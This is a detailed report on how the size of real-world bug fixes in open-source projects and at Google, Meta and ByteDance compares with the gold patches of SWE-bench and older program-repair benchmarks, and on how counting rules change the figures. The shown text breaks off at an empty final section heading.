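# The size of real-world bug fixes compared with benchmark tasks for code-repair models

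## What counts as the size of a bug fix

The size of a bug fix is the amount of code that developers change to correct a fault. Researchers count the files, lines, or separate places in the code that a fix changes. People who built automated repair tools were already measuring fix size in the 2010s, before today's language models. They wanted to know which bugs their tools could fix, since most of those tools could change only one place in a program.

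The question has returned with coding agents, language models that can search, edit and run code over many steps. Their developers report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can grade automatically. The widely used SWE-bench consists of past fixes from open-source projects. Critics object that these fixes are smaller than the ones engineers face at work, so a high score is weak evidence of usefulness there. Both sides quote figures that depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

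Most of the evidence comes from projects that keep their code in a repository, which stores files and the history of changes to them. Someone who notices a bug reports it as an issue in the project's tracker (issues can also request new features). A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other project members review and may merge into the main code. A pull request contains one or more commits, each a change saved to the history as a unit.

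A patch is a text record of all the changes in one fix. For each changed file, it has a header with the file's path, followed by one or more hunks, each covering one contiguous edited region. Within a hunk, a plus sign marks each added line and a minus sign marks each removed line. The usual format has no sign for an edited line, so a change to a single character appears as one removed line and one added line. Much of the disagreement over size comes from this.

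### How a SWE-bench task works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned pull requests from 12 popular Python projects into tasks. It kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file, then split each one's changes by file path. Changes to files with a word such as "test" or "testing" in their path went into the test patch. The rest became the gold patch, the developers' own fix, which serves as the reference solution. A changed documentation page therefore stays in the gold patch and adds to its size.

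Next they installed each project as it stood before the fix, ran the tests from the test patch, applied the gold patch and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed before the gold patch and passed after it. Of 93,139 pull requests, 11,407 became candidates and 2,294 became tasks.

A model that attempts a task receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The issue averages 195 words and the repository 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The model must write a patch without seeing the gold patch or the test patch. A grading program restores the old code, applies the test patch and then the model's patch, and runs the tests. The tests that failed before the developers' fix must now pass, and the tests that already passed must still pass. Every task has at least one test of the first kind, and the median task has 51 of the second.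 A task is unresolved if any of these tests fails or has no result. The resolved rate is the share of tasks that a model resolves.

The grading program does not compare the model's patch with the gold patch, so a model can pass with a fix that is shorter or longer than the developers' fix, or in a different file. The "size of a task" is therefore the size of one known solution, and a smaller fix may also be adequate.

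### Why size bears on realism

Jimenez and colleagues present their tasks as real-world software engineering, citing gold patches that span several functions and files. A benchmark is realistic in a useful sense if an agent's resolved rate on it roughly predicts the agent's success on the bugs engineers have. The objection that benchmark patches are too small holds only if they are smaller than workplace fixes and larger fixes are harder for agents.

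Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, explain why larger fixes may be harder for an agent. The agent first has to find the faulty code, which is more work when the fix is spread over many files and places. It then has to write the change, and each extra line is another chance to make a mistake. They present the point about longer edits as an intuition, and a one-line fix may still take a day to find. They conclude that success on SWE-bench may not indicate success on Google's own bugs, which differ in size and in other ways.

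*Dissection of a Bug Dataset* (Sobreira, Durieux and colleagues, 2018) made a similar argument about an earlier generation of tools. Some older collections held many single-line bugs, and a tool that can fix those may not be able to make fixes that spread over many lines. The paper studied Defects4J, then a collection of 395 bugs from six Java projects.

### Four measures

The simplest measure of a fix's size is the number of files it edits. A task is single-file if its gold patch edits one file and multi-file if the patch edits more than one.

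The number of hunks is the number of separate places a fix changes. Nashid, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches*, define a hunk as a block of consecutive edits to one region, and a multi-hunk patch as one with two or more such blocks in non-contiguous regions. In practice they count the header lines that open each hunk in the patch text, which can give a different number. Git, the version-control program most of these projects use, prints three unchanged lines on each side of an edit by default (*diff-context-options*, 2025), so two edits with six or fewer unchanged lines between them share one header. For example, Sobreira and colleagues count two edited regions in Closure-40, a fix from Defects4J, but the regions are only two lines apart and would share one header in Git's default output.

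Changed lines are the added lines plus the removed lines, and this report keeps to that rule unless it states another.

Patch spread is the number of unchanged lines between consecutive edits in each file, summed over all files in the patch. Rondon and colleagues count every unchanged line, while Sobreira and colleagues leave out blank lines and comments. Under both versions, a patch that makes one edit in each of two files has a spread of zero, however far apart the files are in the project. Spread measures only scatter within files, so readers also need the file count.

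Nashid and colleagues tried to capture what these counts miss. They sort multi-hunk patches into five classes, from all hunks in the same method, through the same file and the same package, to files that share almost none of their directory path. They also define a score, hunk divergence, for how unlike one another the hunks are. For a patch with n hunks the score is

ln(n) × (the average divergence over all pairs of hunks),

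where the divergence of a pair runs from 0 to 1 and combines differences in the text, in the position within the program's structure, and in the file path. Five identical edits, such as a repeated renaming, score 0. Five edits that differ as much as possible score ln(5), or about 1.61. A plain hunk count gives five in both cases.

### Choices that change the count

Researchers differ in how they count an edited line. Sobreira and colleagues pair each removed line with an added line next to it and count the pair as one modified line, while the sum of added and removed lines counts it as two. Closure-40, which edits one line and deletes two others, has a size of 3 by their rule and 4 by the sum. When a developer replaces m lines with n lines, the sum is m + n and the paired count is the larger of m and n. The sum is therefore at most twice the paired count, so a larger gap between two published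 figures must also have another cause. In Defects4J, the two rules agree on the 127 of 395 patches that only add or only remove lines, and the sum is exactly double the paired count on the 107 that consist entirely of modified lines.

The program diffstat can produce both counts. It reports insertions and deletions separately, but an option merges them to approximate the number of modified lines, as Dickey (2024) explains in *diffstat(1)*. How deletions pair with insertions also depends on how the comparison program lines up the old and new files. The manual of GNU diff, a standard comparison program, has an example in which the lines a, b, c become c, b, a. If the program treats c as unchanged, it reports two lines removed above it and two added below it, which makes four lines by either rule. If it treats b as unchanged, it reports one line replaced above it and one below it, which makes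 four changed lines but only two edited ones.

Tests matter more, because a developer can write a hundred lines of them for a one-line repair. A model on SWE-bench does not have to write the tests, so sizes in this report exclude them unless stated otherwise. In *Security Fix Dynamics*, Beale (2026) leaves out documentation and text files as well as tests when measuring fixes to the Linux kernel.

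The size of a fix also depends on the unit counted. SWE-bench counts the whole pull request as one fix. Studies of project history often count each commit, but a developer may split a fix across several commits or submit it as a patch series, a group of commits meant to be merged together. Beale's mean size for kernel security fixes more than triples when the commits in a series count as one fix, though this is an upper estimate.

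*SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounted the reference patches of seven benchmarks. It counted files from the file headers, excluded test patches, and summed added and deleted lines. Its mean for SWE-bench is 37.7 changed lines, while Jimenez and colleagues, who also sum additions and deletions, report 32.8. Differences of this size between two sources are not worth explaining.

### One fix, counted several ways

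Suppose a program crashes on empty input. The developer corrects one line in file A and adds a three-line check forty lines further down. The developer then edits one line in file B to match and adds a 12-line test file to confirm the repair.

| Counting rule | Files | Hunks | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tests, added plus removed | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Without tests, edited line counted once | 2 | 3 | 5 |
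| With tests, added plus removed | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| With tests, edited line counted once | 3 | 4 | 17 |

The 7 lines are two for the edit in file A (one removed, one added), three for the check, and two for the edit in file B. The patch spread is 40 lines, all in file A, or 30 under Sobreira and colleagues' rule if ten of those lines are blank or comments. If the check were five lines below the edit in file A, Git would by default print both under one header, and counting headers would give two hunks, excluding tests.

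Now suppose the developer commits the changes to each file separately, with the tests in a third commit. If we leave out the tests, measuring by commit gives two fixes of 5 and 2 changed lines, with a mean of 3.5, while measuring by pull request gives one fix of 7 lines. The same repair can therefore measure anywhere from 3.5 to 19 lines, depending on the counting method.

### Means and medians

A patch must change at least one line but has no maximum size. Collections of patches therefore have many small patches and a few very large ones, which pull the mean above the median. For example, if nine patches change 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 14, 30 and 286 lines, the median (the middle value) is 7 and the mean is 40, larger than eight of the nine patches. Removing the largest patch lowers the mean to 9.25 but the median only to 6. Doubling the largest patch instead would raise the mean to about 72 and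 leave the median at 7.

Patch sizes in SWE-bench are right-skewed, with a mean of 32.8 changed lines and a median of about 15. The longest gold patch, at 5,888 lines, accounts for 2.6 lines of the mean by itself.

The mean times the number of patches gives the total amount of changed code, which is what someone estimating a workload needs. The median is the better guide to the size of fix an engineer or an agent will usually meet. Comparing the mean of one collection with the median of another is misleading, because the two figures can differ widely within a single collection. In the nine invented patches, they differ by a factor of nearly six.

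## Fix sizes in open-source project histories

Open-source projects publish their full commit histories, so researchers can measure thousands of fixes. They first have to identify the commits that fix bugs. Some search commit messages for words such as "fix" and "bug". Others look for an issue number in the message that leads to a bug report. In a few projects, developers label their own fixes. The method affects the measured sizes, because a keyword search finds quick fixes for unreported bugs, which have no issue number.

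### The Linux kernel

Beale measured fixes in the Linux kernel using its history up to November 2026. The main sample is 18,726 commits from 2021 to 2026 that repair a published security flaw. Since February 2024, the kernel's developers have assigned an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, to every fix with a plausible security consequence, and they have also added entries for earlier fixes.

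The median fix changes 7 source lines and the mean is 15.7. Only 1.8% of the fixes change more than 100 lines. Beale excluded 21 commits from these figures because they delete whole components, such as drivers. One of them deletes 168,000 lines. Including these commits raises the mean to 27 and leaves the median at 7.

Kernel developers often add a "Fixes:" line to a commit message to name the earlier commit that introduced the bug. Among 141,406 commits with this line, the median size is 6 lines, and the mean was 14 or 15 lines in every year from 2014 to 2025. Commits without the line, which include new features and clean-ups, are larger, with a median of 15 lines and a mean of 48 in a random sample from 2021 to 2025. Security fixes are about the same size as other kernel fixes.

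Beale also sorted 101,161 of the tagged fixes, from 2014 to 2024, into size classes that go up to 1,000 lines. Multiplying the number of fixes in each class by their mean size gives the number of lines changed in that class, and so its share of all changed lines.

| Lines changed | Share of fixes | Share of all changed lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50% | 9% |
| 6–20 | 33% | 25% |
| 21–40 | 10% | 20% |
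| 41–1,000 | 8% | 46% |

A benchmark that sampled fixes at random from this history would consist mostly of tiny patches. But if developers' effort were proportional to the number of lines, nearly half of it would go into the 8% of fixes longer than 40 lines.

Kernel bugs that stay hidden for years do not need bigger repairs than newer ones. The median security fix is 7 lines whether the bug is less than a year old, one to four years old, or older, and the 90th percentile is 35 or 36 lines in all three groups. Beale concludes that the difficulty of finding a bug and the size of its repair are unrelated, though an old bug may simply lie in code that rarely runs. Beale also notes that the finding applies to lines, not developers' time. The monthly median for security fixes stayed between 7 and 9 lines in 2026, when developers were merging two to three times as many fixes a month as before and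 many developers were using AI tools.

### Commits and whole repairs

Kernel maintainers tell contributors to solve one problem per patch, so a larger repair often goes in as a series of small commits. The kernel's history does not record which commits formed a series, so Beale grouped commits that had the same author and committer and landed within five minutes of each other. By this rule, 39% of the security fixes belong to a series. Adding up the lines in each series raises the median from 7 to 12 and the mean from 15.7 to 51, and 2.8% of the series exceed 300 lines. These are upper estimates, since an author may submit unrelated patches together.

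The mean rises far more than the median when researchers count whole series of commits instead of single commits, so single-commit counts mainly understate the size of large repairs. The kernel's per-commit figures reflect its maintainers' preference for small commits as well as the size of the bugs. A series more closely matches the pull requests behind SWE-bench tasks. SWE-bench's mean of 32.8 lines is twice the kernel's mean per commit but about two-thirds of its mean per series.

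Developers in other projects also split repairs across several commits. Zhong and Su (2015), in *An Empirical Study on Real Bug Fixes*, examined more than 9,000 fixes from six Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation, using data they collected in February 2014. They used issue numbers to find fixes for reported bugs and checked in the tracker that each issue was a bug. Developers had used 11,958 commits to fix 6,381 such bugs, or nearly two commits per bug. Even a series of commits may not fix a bug completely. In the kernel, developers write about one follow-up fix within two years for every 13 tagged fixes.

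### Files, hunks and statements

In the projects Zhong and Su studied, more than 80% of bugs required changes to fewer than four Java source files. About 10% of the reported bugs, and about 20% of the unreported bugs that the researchers found by keyword search, required no change to Java code. Developers fixed those by correcting configuration files, manuals or files in other languages.

An earlier kernel study, *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (Koyuncu, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2017), compared fixes from June 2005 to October 2016 by how developers had made them. It covered 4,417 hand-written patches whose commit messages link to a bug report, over 700 patches whose messages credit a bug-finding tool, and 4,050 patches that mention Coccinelle, a program that finds every occurrence of a faulty pattern and applies the same correction to each.

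Most patches edit a single file, however developers made them. Hand-written patches are the most likely to have several hunks. More than 20% of them edit at least two files, and almost 70% change at least five lines, whereas over 40% of Coccinelle patches change at most two lines. But Coccinelle patches are also the most likely to edit five or more files (5.6% do), because developers use the tool to repeat one small, simple fix across the kernel.

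The hand-written patches look somewhat larger than kernel fixes in general, half of which change five lines or fewer in Beale's data. The comparison is only suggestive because the periods differ, but a difference would be plausible. People who file bug reports have usually noticed that something is broken, while checkpatch, the most frequently credited tool in the 2017 study, mainly checks coding style. SWE-bench includes only fixes that resolve an issue, so its patches should resemble the hand-written group more than the rest.

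A file count is a poor measure of how much a developer changed within each file, so Zhong and Su counted repair actions. An action adds, deletes, updates or moves one element of the code, such as a statement. Several edits inside the same statement count once, and changes to tests do not count. More than 70% of the modified source files needed at least two actions. In more than 40% of the files, some actions depended on each other through the program's data, so a developer could not safely make one without considering another. The most common actions were edits to Javadoc, the comments from which Java's reference documentation is generated, so the total includes changes that are not repairs in the usual sense.

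The smallest bug fixes change a single statement. For *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019), Karampatsis and Sutton searched the histories of 1,000 popular Java projects for commit messages with words such as "fix", "bug" and "error". Of the 883,982 matching commits, 86,771 (about 10%) changed only single statements. In a smaller set of 100 projects, the share was about 11%.

Neither share is quite the proportion of one-statement bugs. The filter drops any commit that adds a Java file, so it excludes a one-statement repair committed with a new test file. It also accepts commits that change single statements in several places, and commits that passed averaged almost two such changes. Small fixes are more common in the kernel data, which leave out tests. There, 28% of the tagged fixes in Beale's size classes change one or two lines, with a one-line edit counted as two.

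Single-statement fixes often follow familiar patterns. Karampatsis and Sutton wrote 16 templates for mistakes such as using the wrong variable name or swapping two arguments, and a third of the single-statement changes matched one. *TSSB-3M* (2022) reports that 40% to 43% of single-statement bugs in Python fit such a pattern.

### Programming languages

A project's programming language affects how many lines a fix takes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Bug Resolution Characteristics in Popular Programming Languages*, compared 46 popular GitHub projects in each of ten languages. They searched commit messages for "fix" and "bug", and a manual check showed that 95% of the matching commits were bug fixes. They counted changed lines of executable code in the project's main language. They excluded comments and documentation but included test code, because they regard updating tests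 as part of fixing a bug.

These comparisons use the median fix in each project, then the median project in each language. Fixes in Java and C# changed 2.2 times as many lines as fixes in Ruby, and touched twice as many files as fixes in Ruby or Python. Fixes in languages that check types while a program runs, such as Python and Ruby, changed 37.5% fewer lines than fixes in languages that check types before it runs, such as Java, C# and Go.

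The ranking of languages by fix size probably reflects the languages more than their bugs, because Zhang and colleagues got a similar ranking for commits that do not fix bugs. They also found only weak correlations between the size of a project's fixes and the size of its code base.

The original SWE-bench is entirely in Python, so some of the gap between its patches and those of a Java or C# project would exist even if the bugs were equally hard. Fix sizes also vary between projects. Beale's provisional median for security fixes is 10 lines in TensorFlow (a machine-learning library), 34 in Django (a Python web framework) and 66 in OpenClaw (an AI agent). Beale warns that these medians combine the effects of language, project age, conventions and the choice of fixes.

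Fix size did not correspond to how long bugs stayed open. Java and Go projects had larger fixes than Ruby projects but resolved bugs faster. Developers in the median Ruby project took 2.5 times as long to resolve a bug as those in the median Java project. Resolution time was measured from when the issue was opened to the last comment before it closed. This includes time when nobody was working on the bug, so it is weak evidence about effort.

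### What a size limit removes

Many collections of fixes leave out large patches. *BugsPHP* (Pramod, De Silva and colleagues, 2024) contains fixes from popular projects in PHP, a language for web servers, for training and testing automated repair tools. It includes only fixes that changed at most three files and 50 lines. Its training set has 653,606 commits from 4,483 projects, from the early 2020s.

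| Files changed | Share | Lines changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 1–10 | 67.1% |
| 2 | 14.2% | 11–20 | 15.6% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 21–30 | 7.7% |
| 4 or more | excluded | 31–40 | 4.8% |
| | | 41–50 | 4.8% |
| | | 51 or more | excluded |

Three-quarters of the PHP fixes that passed the filter edit one file, but the share among all PHP fixes could be lower. If PHP developers edited four or more files in a fifth of their fixes, the most that Zhong and Su's Java figures allow, the single-file share of all fixes would be 61%.

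The line counts also suggest that many fixes exceed the 50-line limit. The number of fixes halves from the 11–20 line class to the 21–30 line class and drops by more than a third in the 31–40 line class, to 31,081. It then barely changes, with 30,760 fixes of 41 to 50 lines.

Discarding every fix above 40 lines from the 101,161 kernel fixes in Beale's size classes would remove only 8% of them, but it would lower the mean from 14.2 to 8.3 lines. The median would fall by only about a line. BugsPHP's limit of 50 lines would have a slightly weaker effect. A collection with a size limit can therefore badly understate the mean fix size while still giving a fair idea of the median.

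*A Deeper Look into Bug Fixes*, by Soto, Thung and colleagues, sets no limit on the number of files in a fix. It uses Boa, a service for querying the histories of many projects at once, which identified 4.59 million bug-fixing commits in Java projects on GitHub as of September 2015. The median was 2 files per commit and the mean was 11.3, counting every file added, changed or deleted, including build settings, documentation and files of unknown type. The mean for Java files alone was 4.47, which is still more than BugsPHP allows in a single fix.

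Soto and colleagues were surprised by the mean and suggested that commits may contain documentation or other work besides the fix. They also relied on Boa to classify commits as fixes, and note that identifying fixes precisely is an open problem, so some of the commits may not be fixes at all. BugsPHP may also include commits that aren't fixes, because Pramod and colleagues accepted any commit message with words such as "issue", "problem" or "error". Zhang and colleagues had rejected "issue" as a search term because only about 30% of the commits it found were bug fixes.

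The BugsPHP test set has 513 bugs from 15 projects, each with at least one test that fails before the fix. Of the fixes, 92.2% edit one file, compared with 76.3% in the training set. The share of fixes with ten lines or fewer is almost the same in both sets, at about 68%. The two sets come from different projects, so the need for a failing test may not be the only reason for the gap in single-file fixes.

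### Unrelated changes inside fixes

Developers often include other work in the commit that fixes a bug, such as tidying the code around the fault, correcting a comment or fixing a second problem. Researchers call such a commit tangled. Counting the lines changed in a tangled commit overstates the size of the fix.

In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) measured how much commit sizes overstate the size of bug fixes. They studied 2,328 bugs from 28 Java projects, fixed in 3,498 commits with 289,904 changed lines. Four people labelled each line as part of the fix, a test, documentation, whitespace, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) or an unrelated improvement. A label was accepted if at least three of the four agreed.

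Of the changed lines, 25.1% were part of the fix, 39.6% were tests and 14.0% were documentation. The labellers did not agree on another 8.9%. In production code, meaning Java files other than tests and examples, 49.2% of the changed lines were part of the fix, 21.7% were documentation, mostly comments, and 7.4% were whitespace. Refactoring and unrelated improvements together made up 4.3%, which is probably an underestimate because the labellers disagreed most often about whether a line belonged to the fix or to one of these two categories.

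Dividing these totals by the number of bugs shows what the choice of lines does to the mean size of a fix.

| Lines counted | Mean per bug |
|---|---|
| All changed lines | 125 |
| Production code only | 62 |
| Production code that is part of the fix | 31 |

The last figure would be 40 if every disputed line that at least one person marked as part of the fix did belong to it. So leaving out tests halves the mean, but the remainder is still 1.6 to 2 times the size of the repair itself.

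Tangling inflates the mean fix size much more than the median. In the median commit, 75% of the changed production lines are part of the fix, so the commit is about a third larger than the repair. Across all commits combined, the share is only 49.2%, because large commits contain proportionally more changes unrelated to the bug, which partly explains the size of many very large "fixes" in project histories.

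Zhang and colleagues got a smaller figure because they asked a narrower question. They read 520 randomly chosen fix commits and found that 14.6% dealt with more than one bug or contained other unrelated code changes. They had already excluded comments and documentation, the largest source of extra lines in Herbold and colleagues' production code. Their figure falls within Herbold and colleagues' estimate that 12% to 35% of bugs have tangling that would mislead research on automated repair.

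The same inflation affects benchmarks to different degrees. SWE-bench's gold patches keep the comments, formatting and any refactoring from the original pull request, whereas unrelated changes were removed by hand from Defects4J's patches. Comparing raw commits with Defects4J therefore makes real fixes look larger relative to the benchmark than they are. The effect is much smaller with SWE-bench, provided that tests are left out on both sides.

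### The typical fix and the tail

In these studies, the typical fix is small. The median is 6 or 7 lines for a kernel commit and at most 12 for a kernel series. Two-thirds of the PHP fixes change ten lines or fewer, though the limit on size inflates that share. The median Java commit in Soto and colleagues' collection changes two files of any kind, and most kernel fixes edit one. Sizes vary by project and language, and Django's provisional median is 34 lines.

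These studies give little reason to think that SWE-bench's typical patch is too small. Its median of about 15 changed lines, documentation included, is higher than the kernel's by either count. None of the studies covers a company's private code, such as Google's, where the typical fix could be different.

The studies also show a long tail of large fixes. The mean is about twice the median for kernel commits, four times for kernel series and more than five times for files in Soto and colleagues' Java commits. Estimates of how heavy the tail is differ, as expected given the studies' different methods. Counting single commits splits large repairs and makes the tail look lighter, tangled changes make it look heavier, and a size limit removes it. No study here corrects for both splitting and tangling, so the size of the largest real repairs remains the least certain measurement. It is also the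 most important one for the claim that benchmarks leave out the hard work.

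## Google's internal bug fixes compared with SWE-bench

In January 2025, Rondon and colleagues compared SWE-bench with a sample of Google's internal bug fixes, which open-source histories don't cover. Google's engineers keep the code of many projects in one shared repository, write it in several languages, and record bugs in an internal tracker.

### The sample of 2,000 fixes

The researchers began with bugs that developers fixed between 26 June and 30 August 2024, leaving out those reported by people outside the company. They required a one-to-one match between bugs and patches. This makes the size of a fix easy to define, but it excludes repairs that took several patches, which are probably larger than average.

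They then kept only fixes that tests could check. They excluded patches to files that are hard to test, such as web pages, database queries and configuration. If a person had reported the bug, the patch had to change at least one source file and at least one test file. If an automated tool had reported it, changing either kind of file was enough. They drew 2,000 of the remaining fixes at random.

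SWE-bench also requires a changed test file, so the two selections are similar up to this point. But the SWE-bench team then ran the tests and kept only a fifth of its candidates. Rondon and colleagues ran no tests on the 2,000 because they wanted to compare the bugs themselves, without the limits of their own agent and testing setup.

### What the comparison found

Google's patches were larger and more scattered than SWE-bench's on every measure. The researchers present most of the results as cumulative curves instead of means or medians.

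| Measure | Google | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Files edited | Up to twice as many | |
| Hunks | Many more | |
| Patch spread (unchanged lines between edits) | Wider | |
| Patches under 100 lines | About 40% | Almost all |
| Bug reports with two or more likely code names | 18% | About 60% |
| Languages | Mostly Java, C++, TypeScript, Kotlin and Python | Python |

If only 40% of Google's patches are under 100 lines, the median is above 100. SWE-bench's median is about 15, so the typical Google patch in this sample is at least six times as long. Programming language can explain only a little of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues' figures for open-source projects imply that fixes in languages such as Java are about 1.6 times as long as fixes in languages such as Python.

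The researchers counted code names in the bug reports, not the patches, by counting every word written in a style that programmers use for names, such as `parse_date` or `DateParser`. The count is rough because it misses one-word names and includes some product names. An engineer or agent often starts by searching the code for names in the report, so a report without any gives them less to search for.

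### Two figures that do not fit together

Rondon and colleagues also give a figure that is hard to reconcile with the 40%. When they later chose bugs for testing an agent, they excluded patches of 150 lines or more, explaining that 150 lines is the 90th percentile of fix size in "a broad set of internal patches".

In the sample of 2,000, about 60% of patches have at least 100 lines. If 90% of the same patches had fewer than 150, then half of Google's fixes would have between 100 and 150 lines. By contrast, most open-source fixes are small, and the number of fixes falls gradually as size increases. The two figures must therefore describe different fixes or count lines differently, unless one of them is a mistake. The paper does not establish which explanation is correct.

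The broad set may include many short fixes that the sample's filters removed. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, studied the fixes that Google's developers wrote in 2024 for null pointer exceptions, errors that occur when a program tries to use a missing value. The most common change, in 69% of the fixes, was to add a check for the missing value, which can take a line or two. Only 39% of the fixes included a change to a test, so a rule that requires one would remove most of them.

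The two figures may also differ in whether they count tests. Rondon and colleagues report the size of "ground-truth patches", by which they mean the developers' whole change, including any tests, and they do not mention removing the tests first. SWE-bench's gold patches exclude tests, so including them in Google's figure would affect the comparison between the two collections.

Counting tests would inflate the number of files as well as the number of lines. Every patch for a human-reported bug in the Google sample changes at least one source file and one test file, so each would count as at least two files. Deng and colleagues found that gold patches in SWE-bench Verified average 1.25 files. Counting the tests would by itself produce roughly the "up to twice as many files" difference.

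In Herbold and colleagues' Java projects, counting only production code halved the mean size of a fix. If the same held at Google, the median in the sample of 2,000 would still exceed 50 lines, more than three times SWE-bench's. But the 90th percentile of the broad set would fall to 75 lines, which is within SWE-bench's range. So the claim that Google's typical fix is several times larger than SWE-bench's depends on the sample of 2,000, and the broad set gives it little support.

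A third possibility is that one of the figures includes unchanged lines. Cheng and colleagues, who work on the same repair system, describe their limit as 150 "unidiff lines" for patches that contain both a fix and a test. A unified diff, the usual patch format, includes headers and unchanged lines. The invented fix from the first section has 19 changed lines, including its tests, but its unified diff would be 47 lines long.

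If the 90th percentile of 150 lines also counts the whole text, the number of changed lines is far below 150. The gap between the two Google figures would then be even wider, unless the researchers measured the sample of 2,000 in the same way.

### The 178-bug evaluation set

Rondon and colleagues also built a smaller set of bugs, GITS-Eval, to test a coding agent. They limited patches to under 150 lines and excluded bug reports with images or video, as well as human-reported bugs that seemed to need long test runs. They ran each bug's tests to check that the tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. They also read the bugs and removed those whose tests required a particular name or value that an agent could not infer.

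This left 78 bugs reported by people and 100 reported by tools. Half of the tool reports came from sanitizers, which detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. The other half came from a tool that finds tests whose results depend on the order they run in.

The machine-reported bugs had patches about as large and as scattered as those in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The human-reported bugs had larger patches, even with the 150-line limit. Part of that difference may again come from tests, since only the patches for human-reported bugs had to include one.

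The agent, Passerine, could view files, search the code, edit files and run tests. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and made 20 separate attempts at each bug, with at most 25 steps per attempt. The researchers counted a bug as solved if any of the 20 patches passed the tests. They then read the passing patches to see whether any did the same thing as the developers' fix.

| Who reported the bug | Bugs | At least one patch passed the tests | At least one patch matched the developers' fix |
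|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Test-order tool | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| Both tools together | 100 | 73% | 43% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The agent did much better on the bugs with smaller patches, but those bugs also came with better reports. A tool's report typically contains instructions for reproducing the failure, so the agent often began by running the failing test. Human reporters gave such instructions much less often, and on their bugs the agent usually began by searching the code.

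The agent often failed on human-reported bugs because it never reached the code that needed fixing. Among attempts that produced no passing patch, it edited a correct file in 53.8% of attempts on machine-reported bugs but only 3.5% of attempts on human-reported bugs. In two-thirds of the failed attempts on human-reported bugs, it never ran a test. The length of the required edit can hardly have mattered in most of these attempts, although a fix spread over several files may have been harder to find.

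The tests also differed in strictness. A patch for a test-order bug passed if the tests worked in one particular order, and many patches that passed did not match the developers' fix. Counting only patches that matched, the agent fixed 12 of the 50 test-order bugs (24%) and 14 of the 78 human-reported bugs (17.9%). With so few bugs, that difference could easily be chance. The 73% and 25.6% therefore reflect the kind of bug, the detail of the report and the strictness of the tests as well as patch size. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing large and small fixes with equally good reports.

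Google's later work suggests that the bug report itself matters. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) collected 174 human-reported bugs under nearly the same rules and ran the agent with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent produced a passing patch for 27% of the bugs in 20 attempts, but a single attempt succeeded only 11% of the time. Because the two studies used different bugs, the similarity between 27% and the first study's 25.6% does not mean that the newer model was no better.

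They then asked another model to predict from each report alone whether the agent would succeed. A single attempt succeeded 21% of the time on the bugs that the model selected. The selected reports contained an average of 5.3 likely code names, compared with 3.0 in the others, and 31% of them mentioned a location in the repository, compared with 12% of the others. These results don't isolate the effect of report quality, because the instructions told the model to look for signs of a simple, localised fix, so it may have picked out smaller fixes as well as better reports.

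### Measurements from other companies

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) measured changes at Meta from 132 tasks in which a developer made one request to an AI coding assistant and then merged the resulting change. Bug fixes were less common among these tasks than either refactoring or new features.

The median change has 39 lines and edits 2 files, while the mean is 697.8 lines and 3.0 files. Without one change of 77,879 lines, the mean would be about 109 lines.

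Jha and colleagues describe their median sizes as comparable to SWE-bench's. Their median of 39 lines is more than twice SWE-bench's, but well below the 100 or more in Google's sample. Their selection probably favours small changes, because they excluded any change that took more than one conversation or that they could no longer undo cleanly in the current code. However, they may have counted test lines, which would make the sizes larger.

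In an earlier Meta study, *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025) built a set of 210 tasks to test how well models write patches once they know which file to edit. They chose 70 small patches (under 10 lines), 70 medium ones (10 to 40 lines) and 70 large ones (over 40 lines). Because they chose equal numbers, the set doesn't show how common each size is at Meta. The cutoffs give only a hint, since the researchers probably wouldn't have called patches of just over 40 lines large if most of the fixes they saw had more than 100.

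Evidence of larger in-house fixes comes from ByteDance. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used two months of records from developers working with coding agents in one internal TypeScript repository of 473,300 lines. They grouped the conversations and commits that served a single goal, so a repair spread over several commits counts as one task. This produced 56 tasks, including 32 bug fixes.

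These tasks cannot show the size of a typical fix at ByteDance, because Lu and colleagues included only tasks with 100 to 5,000 changed lines outside the tests. Almost every SWE-bench patch would be too small to qualify. The collection does show that ByteDance had at least 32 bug fixes of 100 lines or more in two months. Most of these fixes also seem to be single pieces of work, not unrelated changes grouped together. Four engineers who had written the original code reviewed half of the 56 tasks and accepted the grouping of commits in 94.6% of their reviews.

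## Patch sizes across the repair benchmarks

Many of the early program-repair benchmarks, which long predate coding agents, contain Java bugs. Sobreira and colleagues found that the median patch in Defects4J has 4 lines and that 92% of the patches edit a single file. The median patch has 8 lines in Bears, a later collection of 251 Java bugs that Madeiral, Urli and colleagues released in 2019. GitBug-Java, which Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus released in 2024, has 199 bugs that developers fixed in 2023. Its median patch changes 11 lines in two hunks of one file, and the mean is 24.6 lines.

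Sobreira and colleagues count an edited line once. Under the usual rule, which counts it twice, the Defects4J median would be between 4 and 8 changed lines. The median is about 6 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers judged clear and fairly tested. The typical patch is about the same size in both. The repair itself may be smaller in Verified, because its gold patches include unrelated changes that Defects4J leaves out.

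### The sizes side by side

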